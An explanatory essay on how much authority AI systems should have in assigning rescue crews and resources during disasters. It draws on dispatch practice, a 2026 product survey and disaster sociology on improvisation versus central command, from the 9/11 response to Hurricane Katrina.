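# Human oversight of AI coordination during fast-moving disasters

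## What AI coordination and human oversight mean in a disaster

AI coordination is the use of artificial intelligence to decide or propose which people and resources go where, across several teams or organisations. In a disaster, the people include firefighters, ambulance crews, soldiers, utility workers and volunteers, and the resources include boats, helicopters, generators and hospital beds. Human oversight is how people check, stop or correct the system's decisions. Software already helps by merging many reports into one map, ranking them by urgency and suggesting who should respond to each. It is harder to decide whether software should also make the assignments, and what a person can usefully check when an assignment will be out of date in a few minutes.

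### Emergencies, disasters and catastrophes

A disaster is an event whose demands exceed what the usual emergency organisations can meet by their usual routines. A house fire may ruin a family, but it is an everyday emergency because the fire service has crews, vehicles and a routine for it, and the rest of the town carries on. Disasters differ from everyday emergencies in organisation as well as size. Organisations that seldom work together suddenly have to share roads, radio channels and fuel, people outside the emergency services start rescuing their neighbours, and nobody has a full list of who is doing what.

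Disaster researchers reserve the word "catastrophe" for a worse kind of event, one that also cripples the response: fire stations are flooded, officials are among the victims, and neighbouring towns are too badly hit to send help. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, is the usual American example. Good performance on a busy Saturday night shows that a software tool can handle everyday emergencies, but a catastrophe may take away the power, network and operators it needs.

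Coordination also differs from command, which is the authority to give an order and expect obedience. A fire chief has command over the department's own crews. Coordination means getting people to fit their actions together when they do not all answer to the same boss. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, calls emergency management "a distributed function" in which hospitals, utilities, schools, charities and churches do much of the work, and the emergency manager connects them without commanding them. Money complicates coordination further. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), written for the policy programme Aspen Digital, describes a series of workshops where one official explained that the jurisdiction had no shared emergency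 fund. Each department paid for whatever it sent, so every loan of equipment had to be negotiated. An AI program could identify the best boat for a rescue, but the departments would still have to agree on who pays for it.

### How dispatch, operations centres and the Incident Command System work

When someone dials 911 in the United States, the call goes to a local or regional call centre. A call-taker asks where the caller is and what has happened, often following a script that produces a code for the type and urgency of the incident. The code goes into the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system, which logs emergency calls, tracks vehicles and proposes or makes assignments. It compares the incident's location with the position and status of each vehicle and lists the suitable ones, usually the nearest first. A dispatcher, who in a small centre may also be the call-taker, accepts the suggestion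 or picks another vehicle, then alerts the crew by radio or on a screen in the cab. The crew reports when it sets off, when it arrives and when it is free again, and the software uses these reports to update its suggestions. This process depends on accurate reports and a free vehicle. In a disaster, there may be no free vehicles, and the dispatcher must then decide which callers wait.

An emergency operations centre brings together representatives of many organisations when an event is too large for ordinary dispatch. These may include police, fire, public works, health officials, utilities and charities. The centre is usually away from the scene, and its staff do not direct individual rescuers. They collect reports, decide which incidents should get scarce equipment first, and find what the people at the scene ask for. If a county runs out of boats, its centre asks neighbours for help under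 mutual-aid agreements (standing promises to lend crews and equipment), then asks the state, which can ask other states or the federal government, so a request may pass through several offices before a boat is sent.

At the scene, American responders work under the Incident Command System (ICS), the standard scheme for putting responders from many organisations under one temporary hierarchy. California fire agencies developed it in the 1970s after crews from different services struggled to work together on wildfires, and federal policy later extended it to every kind of incident. One incident commander sets the objectives, but where several agencies share legal responsibility, their commanders can set them jointly under an arrangement called "unified command". Under the commander, an operations section carries out the work, a planning section tracks the situation and drafts the plan, a logistics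 section finds supplies, and a finance section tracks costs. Each supervisor should have roughly five subordinates, so the hierarchy gains layers as crews arrive and loses them as crews leave. The commander approves a written plan for a fixed period, often twelve or twenty-four hours, and then the cycle repeats. Sociologists have long disputed how well ICS suits the messiest events.

AI could be used at any of these points. The time a person has to check its output ranges from perhaps an hour, for a commander reading a draft of the next day's plan, to seconds, for a dispatcher with a caller on the line.

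### Four degrees of machine authority

Suppose a river floods a town at night. Forty rescue calls are waiting, and the town has six boats: three from the fire department, two from the sheriff and one from a group of volunteers. Several of the calls come from a care home where the water has reached the ground-floor beds. Boat 4, one of the sheriff's, is closest.

Software with the least authority only provides information. It merges the calls from the care home into one entry and shows it on a map with each boat's last known position. A human coordinator uses the map to choose a boat and gives the order by radio.

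If the software's role is to propose actions, it recommends sending Boat 4 to the care home. Oversight then takes the form of approval, and no boat is sent until a person agrees. The coordinator can accept Boat 4 or choose another boat. If the coordinator is busy with something else and doesn't respond, the people in the care home wait.

Acting subject to veto reverses that default. The software announces that Boat 4 will go, waits perhaps thirty seconds, and sends the order unless the coordinator stops it. Software that acts alone sends the order at once. People can still govern it, but only indirectly. They can set limits beforehand, such as a rule that no volunteer boat enters fast water and no crew leaves a rescue it has begun, then review the log afterwards and correct the rules for the next hour.

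| Degree of authority | What the software does | What the coordinator does | What happens if the coordinator is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Puts calls and boats on a map | Chooses a boat and gives the order | No boat moves |
| Proposing | Recommends Boat 4 | Approves or changes the choice | No boat moves |
| Acting subject to veto | Orders Boat 4 after thirty seconds | Can stop the order in that time | Boat 4 goes, unchecked |
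| Acting alone | Orders Boat 4 at once | Sets limits beforehand, reviews afterwards | Boat 4 goes, within the limits |

Approval and veto both put a person "in the loop", and on a quiet night they may feel much the same. But when forty calls arrive together and the coordinator falls behind, approval leaves boats waiting for orders, while veto lets orders go out that nobody has checked. Which does more harm depends on how often the software is wrong and how dangerous a minute's delay is, and both change during one night.

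Real systems blur the four degrees. Even a map that only informs reflects decisions about what to show. If the system merges two calls as duplicates when one came from the house next door, the coordinator won't see that house. A list ranked by urgency is already close to a proposal. One system can also have different degrees of authority for different actions. It might only provide information about evacuation, propose boat assignments, and reorder fuel without asking anyone. Limits and later review are useful at every degree, and an agency can forbid a program even to propose certain actions. Readers therefore learn very little from the statement that a system has human oversight unless they also know which action the oversight covers, what happens by default, and how long the person has to respond.

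An override is any case of a person replacing, stopping or reversing the system's decision. People other than the coordinator at the screen may also have a reason to attempt one. For example, the crew of Boat 4 may find that a fallen bridge blocks the way.

### Central information and central decision

The response to the same flood could be organized quite differently with the same data. All forty calls and all six boats could appear on one shared map, with each crew picking its next call and marking it as taken. The information would then be central, but the crews would still decide. A central decision, by contrast, is an assignment made at one point for many teams.

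There are sensible reasons both for letting crews choose where to go and for having a central coordinator decide. Six crews who choose for themselves may send three boats to the care home and none to a family on a roof at the other end of town, and a coordinator could prevent that. But the crew of Boat 4 can see the current under the bridge, and the coordinator cannot. Emergency managers call a shared account of the situation a "common operating picture", a phrase that makes it easy to slide from pooling reports to pooling decisions. Agreeing to share its boats' positions does not commit an organisation to taking orders from whoever keeps the map.

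Central decision-making and the use of AI are separate choices. A coordinator with a paper map and a radio can make central decisions without AI, while software on each crew's phone could suggest the next call to that crew alone and let them decide. Arguments against central command therefore do not automatically count against AI, and evidence that an algorithm ranks calls well does not show that one office should direct every boat.

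### What is in use in late 2026

Most of the AI on sale to emergency managers provides information. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Jensen and colleagues searched conference lists, company databases and the web for products that could help with any of 45 emergency management tasks. They found 1,179 products from 717 companies. Of these products, 53% serve disaster response, 36% recovery and 12% preparedness. More than three quarters of the response products help people follow the situation or coordinate an incident. These tools typically supply a forecast, a risk score, a transcript, a draft or an alert that a camera has detected smoke, and someone still has to put these pieces together and decide what to do.

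The counts by task give a rough idea of where assignment comes in. Jensen and colleagues list 516 products for monitoring and sharing information, 340 for coordinating incidents, 118 for requesting, allocating and delivering resources, and 96 for taking requests for help and dispatching someone, with many products appearing under more than one heading. The figure of 340 is inflated by general-purpose platforms and products for which coordination is a secondary function. Some of the 118 calculate routes and crew assignments, but most of them began as tools for commercial vehicle fleets and supply chains. In dispatch, AI mainly assists the call-taker by transcribing, translating and summarising. The catalogue also includes aircraft that can fight fires autonomously and heavy equipment that lets one operator control several machines while clearing debris, but carrying out a task autonomously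 is different from directing another organisation's crew.

Few products on the market offer that second power. Jensen and colleagues describe coordination among several organisations as "weakly automated". Software for managing survivors' cases, for example, mostly tracks one organisation's dealings with a family and leaves out the other agencies and charities helping the same household. They found only one product that supports coordination among the organisations that handle volunteers and donations. They consider four groups of products most important for coordinating incidents, but describe none as assigning the crews of several organisations. One group provides status boards and workflows, another answers questions and writes briefings, and a third displays the positions of people and vehicles. The fourth, software for managing critical events, comes closest because it links agencies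 through automated workflows and messages. Their account identifies no operational system that decides where to send crews from different organisations.

It cannot rule one out, though. Jensen and colleagues relied almost entirely on public information, much of it from vendors, and gathered it partly with language models. This method favours companies with a strong online presence. They did not observe what agencies use or how well it works. Close to half of the products are general tools with no record of use in a disaster, so 1,179 is a count of products an emergency manager might buy. Many would also be useless without an internet connection.

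Emergency call centres offer better evidence of actual adoption, though for more routine tasks. Carey reported in *Survey* (December 2026) that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals who responded thought it should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff. The 42% is hard to interpret because it combines centres that rely on AI every day with those only considering a purchase, and because it is a share of centres although the respondents were individuals. Other reports also suggest cautious adoption. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) describes short-staffed centres that hand non-emergency calls to AI, and Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency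 Calls* (2026) reports that a regional dispatch centre in Massachusetts planned to introduce such a system in phases.

Seattle's fire department used AI for more than two years to analyse medical 911 calls without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that a 2019 memo had warned of bias linked to accents, disabilities and race, and that the warning went unaddressed before the department began using the technology on live calls in 2023. According to the same article, experts now want the department to suspend the technology until a public evaluation is complete. If software misunderstands some callers more than others, dispatchers will have a worse account of those callers' emergencies, even when the AI has the lowest degree of authority and dispatchers make every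 decision. A later review could catch that pattern, but outsiders can hardly ask for one if they don't know the system exists.

Emergency managers want help mostly with information. Greenberg and Anderson report on workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 organisations, held between December 2025 and March 2026. Officials from the 14 jurisdictions in the opening workshops said their most frequent difficulty was situational awareness, which means finding out what is happening and making sense of it. "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026," said one county official. Many of their existing systems cannot exchange data, so even centralised information is not yet possible. The most common current use of AI was a language model for research, notes, translation or drafting plans, in some cases through an employee's personal account. The 40 uses that participants hoped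 for included matching needs with resources. One charity executive wanted AI to connect people in shelters with organisations that could repair their homes. This is coordination across organisations in the full sense, but it takes place over days.

The participants were invited, and their hopes are not evidence that the tools would work. The workshops and the RAND study are also not independent views of the field, because both belong to an initiative that the Markle Foundation launched to spread useful AI in emergency management. Participants did worry, however, that inexperienced staff would miss a model's errors. The guidance that Greenberg and Anderson drew from the discussions calls for a person to validate an AI output before anyone acts on it, which corresponds to approval in the flood example. They illustrate this with an experienced planner checking a language model's assessment of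 a written plan, a task that can wait a few hours.

Someone would have to be at the screen all night to approve rescue boats, and many places would struggle to provide that person. Greenberg and Anderson note that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and that nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff.

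## Central command and improvisation

A county with one emergency manager, or none, has an obvious reason to want software that assigns the boats by itself. Disaster sociologists distrusted central assignment long before such software existed, and most of their reasons apply whether a person or a program does the assigning. As an argument against central AI decisions, they run like this:

1. Disasters create needs that planners did not foresee, so responders must improvise.
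2. The knowledge this takes lies scattered among the people on the spot.
3. The links that would carry that knowledge to the centre fail.

Therefore, a central system whose assignments people must follow will often do worse than teams that adjust to one another.

The conclusion is narrow enough to allow a shared map and software that only makes suggestions. Because it is a comparison, an example of a head office making mistakes supports it only if the teams would have done better on their own. Premises 2 and 3 could be false in a city with good sensors and sturdy networks, while premise 1 has to hold for disasters everywhere.

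### Chaos or continuity

Much of the relevant sociology comes from the Disaster Research Center, which began its field studies in 1963 and is now at the University of Delaware. Russell Dynes, one of its founders, thought that emergency planners had taken the wrong picture of disasters from the military. *Preparedness Planning* (Dynes 1995) sums up that picture as chaos, command and control, and a related journal article by Dynes traces it to early plans for enemy attack. Planners who hold this picture expect ordinary social life to break down in a disaster, with people panicking and organisations failing until somebody imposes order from above. Dynes proposed continuity, coordination and cooperation instead. People in a flooded town are still nurses, parents, plumbers and neighbours, most organisations still function, and the planner's job is to help them fit together. Dynes saw the main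 resource in the people and groups that the military picture treats as a problem.

Sociological research helps show which picture is right. *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (Quarantelli, 1994) draws on about four decades of it. It reports that panic is very rare. Neighbours start searching for survivors before officials arrive, and most people who lose their homes go to relatives or friends, leaving public shelters half empty. Inside organisations, the chain of command seldom breaks down, and hardly anyone disputes that the fire department should fight the fires.

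Authority causes trouble in particular situations. No agency is normally responsible for searching a whole district or burying hundreds of dead, so agencies argue over these tasks or leave them undone. Boundaries of authority that officials could ignore in quiet times start to matter. Senior people work until they collapse, and their replacements lack information that nobody wrote down.

Quarantelli concluded that "control is not coordination". He used "coordination" to mean an agreement among organisations about how to handle particular tasks. Some officials use the word for telling others what they are about to do, and others use it for putting decisions in one office, usually their own. A Canadian team counted 346 organisations at a single large fire near Nanticoke, Ontario, in 1990, and nearly all of them would have had their own bosses. Quarantelli thought that imposing one authority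 on all the organisations in a disaster was impossible, and a bad idea even where it could be done. He saw the spread of the Incident Command System as a "faddish" case of this mistake.

These findings count against command across organisations more than command within them. If each organisation's own hierarchy usually survives a disaster, a program that assigns one fire department's boats to that department's crews can rely on existing authority. If the program also gives orders to the sheriff's boats and the volunteers, it relies on authority that may not exist. Quarantelli also made an exception for catastrophes, where the military might be the only national institution still working.

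Decision-making also shifts within an organisation during a crisis. *Organizational Communications and Decision Making in Crises* (Dynes and Quarantelli, 1976) draws on the Disaster Research Center's files, which included 145 field studies of organisations in natural and technological disasters. The number of decisions rises, most of all at the lower levels. People consult less before acting, and their superiors approve the decisions afterwards. If decisions come too slowly, new groups form to do the work. One drawback is that when decisions spread out, the parts of an organisation lose track of what the others are doing. Dynes and Quarantelli wrote their results as propositions that hold if everything else stays the same, and they admitted that it doesn't. Their work shows how organisations behave under stress, but not that they would do worse if decisions stayed at the top.

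### Four types of organised response

The Center's researchers sorted the groups that respond to a disaster by whether they do their usual tasks and whether their members work in their usual relationships.

| Type | Tasks | Working relationships | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Usual | Existing | Police officers direct traffic |
| Expanding | Usual | New | A relief charity runs shelters with volunteers who joined that morning |
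| Extending | New | Existing | A tour-boat company carries evacuees |
| Emergent | New | New | Neighbours form a team to search the rubble |

In *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf retell an earlier study's account of a textbook emergent group, which formed during a 1970 wildfire in southern California. Officials could not keep up with registering evacuees and asked the community for help. An officer of a women's club and her husband volunteered, and were soon tracking donations and giving jobs to newcomers. When exhausted firefighters began to arrive, the group turned to feeding them and washing their clothes. It eventually had a first-aid post staffed by two nurses, a stockroom, a food relay to the firefighters and a communications desk. The jobs were ordinary, but the organisation that joined them together had not existed a few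 days before.

A central system built from agency records would have its best information on established organisations. It could list the relief charity, but the charity's strength would change by the hour. It might have the tour-boat company's phone number but no record that its boats were available for rescue work. The group in California could not have been in any database beforehand. Quarantelli regarded trying to use only established organisations as a clear sign of poor management, and a system that can assign only listed units would have that failing by design.

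### What counts as improvisation

Improvisation means devising and carrying out a course of action at nearly the same time, outside the plan or routine. Mendonca and Fiedrich (2004) add that it takes creativity under a tight time limit and aims at some objective, so merely doing something unusual does not count.

Suppose Boat 4's engine fails on the way to the care home, and the coordinator sends Boat 2. This is flexibility, because the routine already allows for a substitute. If the care home's staff lash mattresses together and float residents out while the water is still rising, they are improvising. If the county spends the following month designing a better raft, it is planning again. The boundaries are not sharp. Some researchers count even a simple substitution of people or equipment as mild improvisation, so the amount of improvisation found in a disaster depends partly on the definition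 used.

Responders sometimes improvise because somebody planned badly, but they may also have to when the plan was sound. Mendonca and Fiedrich describe several ways this can happen: the emergency changes until the plan no longer applies, responders have to combine several plans in unexpected ways, another emergency takes the resources, or a task comes up that belongs to no organisation. No planner could prevent all of these problems. Preparation also gives people resources for improvising, such as skills, equipment and the phone numbers of people who trust them. *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* treats improvisation as a separate capacity, concerned with what needs doing now, whereas a plan sets out what ought to be done.

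The planning scholar David Alexander is less welcoming of improvisation and considers it negligent not to keep it to the necessary minimum (cited in Malešič, 2021, *Institutional and emergent improvisation in response to disasters in Slovenia*).

Tricia Wachtendorf and James Kendra distinguish three kinds of improvisation. In reproductive improvisation, people recreate something they have lost. In adaptive improvisation, they change something that no longer works well enough. In creative improvisation, they produce something the organisation did not have before. Malešič also distinguishes between improvisation by formal organisations, by emergent groups, and by both together.

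One difficulty in judging premise 1 is that it comes close to being true by definition. The sociologist Kathleen Tierney has argued that an event which requires no improvisation is probably not a disaster. If so, finding improvisation in every disaster would only reflect how we define the word. Malešič found plenty of improvisation in six Slovenian disasters between 2003 and 2017, from small changes of procedure to whole new management structures. But Malešič chose those cases partly for how much improvisation they contained, so they can't show how common it is.

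The other difficulty with Premise 1 is that most needs in a disaster are quite predictable. Quarantelli himself endorsed a list of six functions that nearly every disaster calls for: warning, evacuation, shelter, emergency medical care, search and rescue, and protecting property. Planners can foresee that people will need to leave a flooded town, but not who will turn up to help, what those people will bring, or which rules will get in the way. Premise 1 is better stated as the claim that disasters create mostly familiar needs that the planned means cannot meet. This version has good support, and it is less daunting for AI designers because they could at least give a system the right list of needs in advance.

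### New York in September 2001

Researchers from the Disaster Research Center observed improvisation unusually closely after the attack on the World Trade Center. They reached New York within two days and spent more than 750 hours over two months observing at planning meetings, supply depots, checkpoints and the site itself.

The city's emergency operations centre was at 7 World Trade Center. Its staff evacuated that morning, and the building later collapsed. They had no contingency plan for losing the centre. After working from a police academy library and other temporary quarters, the Office of Emergency Management moved to Pier 92, a cruise-ship terminal where it had been due to hold a bioterrorism exercise on September 12. There it rebuilt the old centre with computers, fax machines, desks and even carpet. *Reproductive Improvisation and the Virtues of Sameness* (2012) gives four reasons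 why officials amid upheaval tried to copy their old office as closely as possible: substitutes were available, the wider system around them was stable, there was pressure to keep the status quo, and the staff still had a mental map of the old centre, which grew into a shared idea of the new one. The staff saw no conflict between improvising and having a central office, which was one of the first things they improvised.

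Other work at the pier went well beyond copying. Ground Zero had changed so much that even New Yorkers lost their bearings, and responders needed to know where the command posts, respite centres and washing stations were. The old centre had mapping equipment, but at Pier 92 city specialists, software company staff, professors and students built a large central mapping operation that nobody had planned. Kendra and Wachtendorf compare it to a map factory. It added a customer service desk and then an online queue for requests.

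The office also began using a new program, E-Team, to track requests for supplies and equipment. It had chosen the software shortly before the attack, and few people at the pier had used it. One logistics officer complained that the middle of an emergency was a bad time to introduce new software. But E-Team made agencies less likely to send the same thing twice, and by the time an airliner crashed in Queens that November, the staff knew the program well enough to manage the response with it. The case suggests that responders can improvise while using central software.

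On September 11, 2001, with many routes out of Lower Manhattan closed, people gathered along the southern shore. Ferries, tugs, tour boats, dinner-cruise boats and private craft picked them up, some on their own initiative and some after the Coast Guard called for every available vessel. Coast Guard officials estimated that about 500,000 people left by water. An executive of Circle Line, a tour-boat company that moved some 30,000 people on six boats, said, "It wasn't any kind of coordinated effort. We just started doing it."

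The evacuation fleet organised itself at first, but Coast Guard officers soon began coordinating it. They assigned arriving vessels from a harbour pilots' boat and later from a cutter. One officer called the evacuation "ad hoc", while another described it as an extension of the agency's existing plan for catastrophic search and rescue.

The Coast Guard also divided the decisions sensibly. Every passenger vessel has a certificate that limits how many people it may carry, but on September 11, inspectors at the piers had authority to let boats exceed the limit if they judged it safe. They could err by overloading a boat or by leaving behind people who might have escaped, and the limit could protect only against overloading. An officer on the cutter could tell a ferry which pier to go to, but someone at the pier was better placed to decide whether it could take another fifty people.

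The response in New York is strong evidence that improvisation can work at enormous scale, but it offers little evidence that improvisation works better than direction, because we can't observe how the same day would have gone under a different arrangement. Kendra and Wachtendorf also took their definition of creativity from research on business, where an act must be both new and appropriate to count as creative. That definition excludes failures, although Kendra and Wachtendorf do discuss the trouble that creative acts caused for other people.

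### Hurricane Katrina

Four years later, the response to Katrina failed so badly that both sides of the debate cited it as evidence. Wachtendorf and Kendra argued soon afterwards, in *Improvising Disaster in the City of Jazz*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, that part of the trouble was too little improvisation. Trucks full of ice reportedly reached their destinations and then sat there while someone called Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) headquarters for instructions, and nobody seems to have felt free to unload them in the meantime. FEMA waited for specific requests from state and local officials, who did not know enough about conditions to make them.

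Moynihan (2007), in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, studied the official inquiries and found too little command. At least three operational commands were at work in the response to Katrina. A federal coordinating officer ran one jointly with the state. The man who took over as the homeland security secretary's representative on the ground set up another, although his job was not supposed to involve operational decisions. A military task force took requests directly from local governments and acted on them without going through the joint office. Other officials turned up and bypassed everyone. This led to duplicated and uncoordinated work in a response that eventually involved more than 500 organisations.

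The two diagnoses are compatible. A response can have too many commanders and also give frontline workers too little discretion, and either problem can hold up a truckload of melting ice. Central AI decisions would help with the first problem only if all three commands agreed to use the same system, and they had struggled to agree on anything. Centralizing decisions could also make the second problem worse if drivers learned to wait for the system's instructions as they had waited for instructions by telephone.

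The water and air rescues went much better. By one estimate the Coast Guard rescued more than 22,000 people, even though the hurricane had destroyed its staging station at Gulfport, Mississippi, and its crews did not normally do urban rescues on this scale. Civilians with boats joined in, some on their own initiative and some because political leaders had asked. The SSRC essay attributes the success to field commanders who could act fairly independently, experienced crews, versatile training, and a shared understanding of the mission between the Coast Guard and the civilians.

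This is probably the best single piece of evidence for teams that adjust to one another, but it has limits. Wachtendorf and Kendra wrote within weeks of the storm, using press reports and official statements, and called for systematic research. The rescue total does not show how many houses two crews both searched or how many no crew reached. The Coast Guard is also a disciplined service with ranks, so its success supports delegating decisions within a hierarchy at least as much as doing without one. Katrina was also a catastrophe, and Quarantelli had allowed that the usual advice might not hold for catastrophes.

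### The case for a commander

Moynihan thinks the Incident Command System is a hierarchy for running a network, so a debate that sets hierarchy against network misdescribes it. Its organisation chart looks like an army's, but the people on it come from separate organisations and keep some independence. They cooperate partly because the hierarchy requires it and partly because they trust one another. If that is right, critics who attack the system as pure command and control are wrong about how successful commanders work.

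The attack on the Pentagon on September 11 is Moynihan's best example. James Schwartz, an assistant chief of the Arlington County fire department, took command within minutes. He kept sole command for the first hours because events were moving too quickly for a committee, then called the main organisations together at six that evening to move to a joint command. He gave key jobs to officers from other fire departments, which is unusual, and invited FEMA into his command post, although local commanders often try to keep it out. Schwartz was able to improvise with the command structure itself because everyone accepted that he was in charge.

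Bigley and Roberts, two organisation scholars whom Moynihan cites, had made a similar case in 2001. They argued that incident command can be flexible if commanders add and drop parts of the structure as needed, let authority pass to whoever has the expertise, and allow crews to improvise within agreed limits. They also noticed that this gets hard when responders come from different places and professions, because each has seen different things and forms a different picture of the event.

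The system has struggled even in the work it was designed for. The Laguna fire of 1993 in California burned about 45 acres a minute over its first six hours. In the southern California fires of 2003, plans rarely stayed valid for more than six hours. In the largest of them, the Cedar fire, plans went out of date before there was a command structure to carry them out, and crews acted alone. Firefighters defended this by distinguishing "independent action", which serves the commander's known intent when command has broken down, from "freelancing", which ignores a command that works. Their commanders accepted the distinction but worried that crews who had acted alone would be hard to bring back under command because they had decided that the centre had failed them.

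According to Malešič, data from the United States and several other countries fit this pattern, in which the system does fairly well in small, routine disasters and worse as events grow more complex and more organisations join. Moynihan's two clear successes, the Pentagon and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, each involved a single site that responders could reach and seal off. Both accounts rely heavily on after-action reports, in which, Quarantelli warned, organisations too often defend their own conduct.

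Spontaneous volunteers caused problems even in successful disaster responses. In Oklahoma City, thousands of people offered help, more than the Red Cross could handle, and some medical volunteers tried to set up their own triage area. Quarantelli, who had faith in ordinary people, still thought that individual volunteers often hinder more than they help, because trained staff have to stop work to find them something to do. He preferred volunteers who came as a group with a leader, such as a church or a social club. Malešič adds that volunteers without skills or protective clothing may be hurt or killed, or may injure the people they are trying to save, and that it is unclear who is then legally responsible.

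Improvisation by skilled people can also create danger. At the World Trade Center, a construction supervisor had about twenty access badges but needed more than twenty workers. Twenty workers went in, one came out with all the badges, and nineteen more went in on the same set. Kendra and Wachtendorf present this as resourcefulness, and the repairs presumably went faster. But the badges were meant to control who entered a hazardous area. If part of the site had collapsed, rescuers relying on a count of badges would have searched for too few people. A supervisor focused on finishing repairs may not consider what rescuers would need to know.

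Fire Engineering's *Battle-Proven Military Principles for Disaster Leadership* describes rescue teams left idle in staging areas and flat-bottomed government boats that nobody used, although the owners had offered them several times. It recommends centralised command, control and planning as the remedy. But the teams were idle because they were waiting for somebody to send them, so the same facts support giving them more freedom to go without orders.

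### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if all three premises are true, the argument also requires that the teams can adjust to one another when the links fail. A boat crew whose radio is dead can't share what it knows with the centre or with the other five crews. People can adjust without a centre when they can see each other or the results of each other's work. The captains off Manhattan could see the crowds on the shore and the other boats coming in, but six crews spread across a dark, flooded town can't see which roofs the others have cleared.

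The amount of help available also matters. Quarantelli found that most disasters eventually bring enough people and equipment, and often too much. Letting captains choose where to go works well when there are boats to spare, because little is lost if two go to the same pier, but the town with six boats and forty calls has none to spare. Hospitals raise a similar problem. Ambulance crews who each sensibly drive to the nearest one can overwhelm it while another is half empty, and no crew can see this from its own vehicle.

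Teams that adjust to one another work better when help is plentiful, tasks are separate and crews can see what the others are doing. Central command works better when something is scarce and one team's choice affects another team far away. Both sets of conditions can occur in one disaster on the same afternoon, which is a reason to decide separately for each kind of assignment whether to direct it centrally. The Coast Guard did roughly that when it directed vessels from the cutter and left the passenger limits to the inspectors.

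*Planning to improvise* criticises crisis planners for still choosing centralised command after decades of research on the value of improvising. The criticism is reasonable, but the research provides better evidence that improvisation happens and often helps than it does on when centralised command would have worked better.

### Can fast replanning replace improvisation?

Some objections to central planning apply only when the planning is slow. Commanders fell behind the Cedar fire partly because too few senior staff had arrived. A program would not need to travel to the command post, and it could recalculate every assignment whenever a crew reported a change. That would remove one of the delays that pushed firefighters into acting alone.

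Whether it would satisfy premise 1 depends on what changes from one plan to the next. If a bridge falls and cuts off Boat 4, a scheduling program can send Boat 2 within a second. This is useful, but it is flexibility rather than improvisation, because the boats, tasks and rules stay the same. In New York, by contrast, dinner-cruise boats became rescue craft, a harbour pilots' boat refuelled fire engines, and an inspector's judgement replaced the load limit on a certificate. A conventional scheduler can't select a boat that is missing from its list or a load that its rules forbid.

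A language model has no such fixed list. It could suggest phoning the tour-boat companies, and might well do so before a tired official thought of it. The idea of a machine that improvises also predates language models. *A cognitive model of improvisation in emergency management*, published in 2007, used research on jazz improvisation to develop a theory of how emergency managers improvise, and implemented the theory as a computer program. The program improvised in one illustrative emergency, which shows that a machine can improvise but not how often its ideas would be good.

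Thinking of the tour boats was only part of the improvisation. The captains also had to agree to come, someone with legal authority had to relax the passenger limits, and an inspector had to look at each boat. *Planning and Improvisation in Emergency Management* describes "spontaneous planning" as a semi-formal process of assessing problems as they unfold and working out possible solutions and the actions they require. A good language model could do a lot of this, but people would still have to carry out the plan, and some of them would be free to refuse. This favours having the model propose assignments, and gives little support to making them binding.

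Closing a road or sinking a boat in a simulation tests how well an AI reschedules. A test of improvisation would have to include a resource that no database lists, a rule that somebody ought to waive, and a group of neighbours who organised themselves an hour earlier and take orders from nobody. Testers would have to count the AI's dangerous suggestions as well as its clever ones. A fair test would compare the AI with crews who have the same reports and choose for themselves, because the argument is about whether central command does better than those crews.

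Speed can also do harm if the program is pursuing the wrong goal. Quarantelli thought an appropriate response mattered far more than a quick one. Fire crews normally rush to a fire, but if they rush towards an unidentified chemical they can turn a small accident into a large one. Ambulance services normally get patients to hospital as fast as possible, but in a disaster with hundreds of injured they need to sort the patients and spread them among hospitals. A program that learned to cut response times in routine emergencies would keep replanning efficiently for that goal in a disaster, where it no longer applied, until somebody noticed and changed the goal.

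Every new plan means new orders for people who are still carrying out the old one. Kendra and Wachtendorf observed that one group's new idea becomes something everyone else has to learn about and adjust to, at a time when they want conditions to stay stable. A program could force this adjustment every few seconds, where a human coordinator might do so twice an hour. Without a rule that no crew leaves a rescue it has begun, the program may keep pulling crews off half-finished rescues for slightly better ones whenever a new call comes in.

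## Local knowledge and what a central system can learn of it

Premise 2 of the argument against central decisions holds that much of what rescuers need is local knowledge, meaning what people at a place know about it now, much of which is never recorded. For example, a crew ordered to leave a half-finished rescue may have just heard someone answer from under the rubble, and the program that issued the order may have no record of it. The premise would matter less if software could collect such knowledge quickly, and software has become much better at this in the past few years.

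### Knowledge of time and place

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central office could plan a whole economy well, because the facts it would need are scattered among millions of people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. If one mind had all the facts, finding the best use for every machine and worker would be a matter of calculation. But a committee of shipping experts, for example, may not know that a particular steamer leaves tomorrow half empty. Hayek called this kind of knowledge "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place".

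Hayek thought that statistics could not carry such knowledge to the centre, because whoever compiles them has to count different things as the same. A count of six boats, for example, leaves out that one sits too deep in the water for the side streets and that another's pilot grew up on the river. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot".

In Hayek's argument, the man on the spot doesn't know enough either, because he can't see how his choice fits with everybody else's. In a market, he gets this information from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and factories everywhere use less of it without knowing why. Rescue work has no such price, so the crew of Boat 4 can't know how badly the far end of town needs a boat unless someone gives them a substitute, such as a shared map of the calls. Hayek's reasoning therefore supports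 local decisions combined with central information much more than it supports crews choosing for themselves without that information.

How much local knowledge a central system can learn depends on the kind of knowledge. Some of it consists of plain facts that nobody has reported yet, such as which flat a deaf man sleeps in or which bridge has fallen. Anyone who knows these facts and has a working phone could pass them on.

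Skills and judgements are harder to pass on. After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, residents trying to free someone started to lift timbers from above, then decided to dig in from the side so that dust wouldn't fall on the person underneath. They later described this to interviewers, and Japan's Cabinet Office included it in a collection of lessons from the earthquake, but they are unlikely to have thought of reporting it to a control room at the time.

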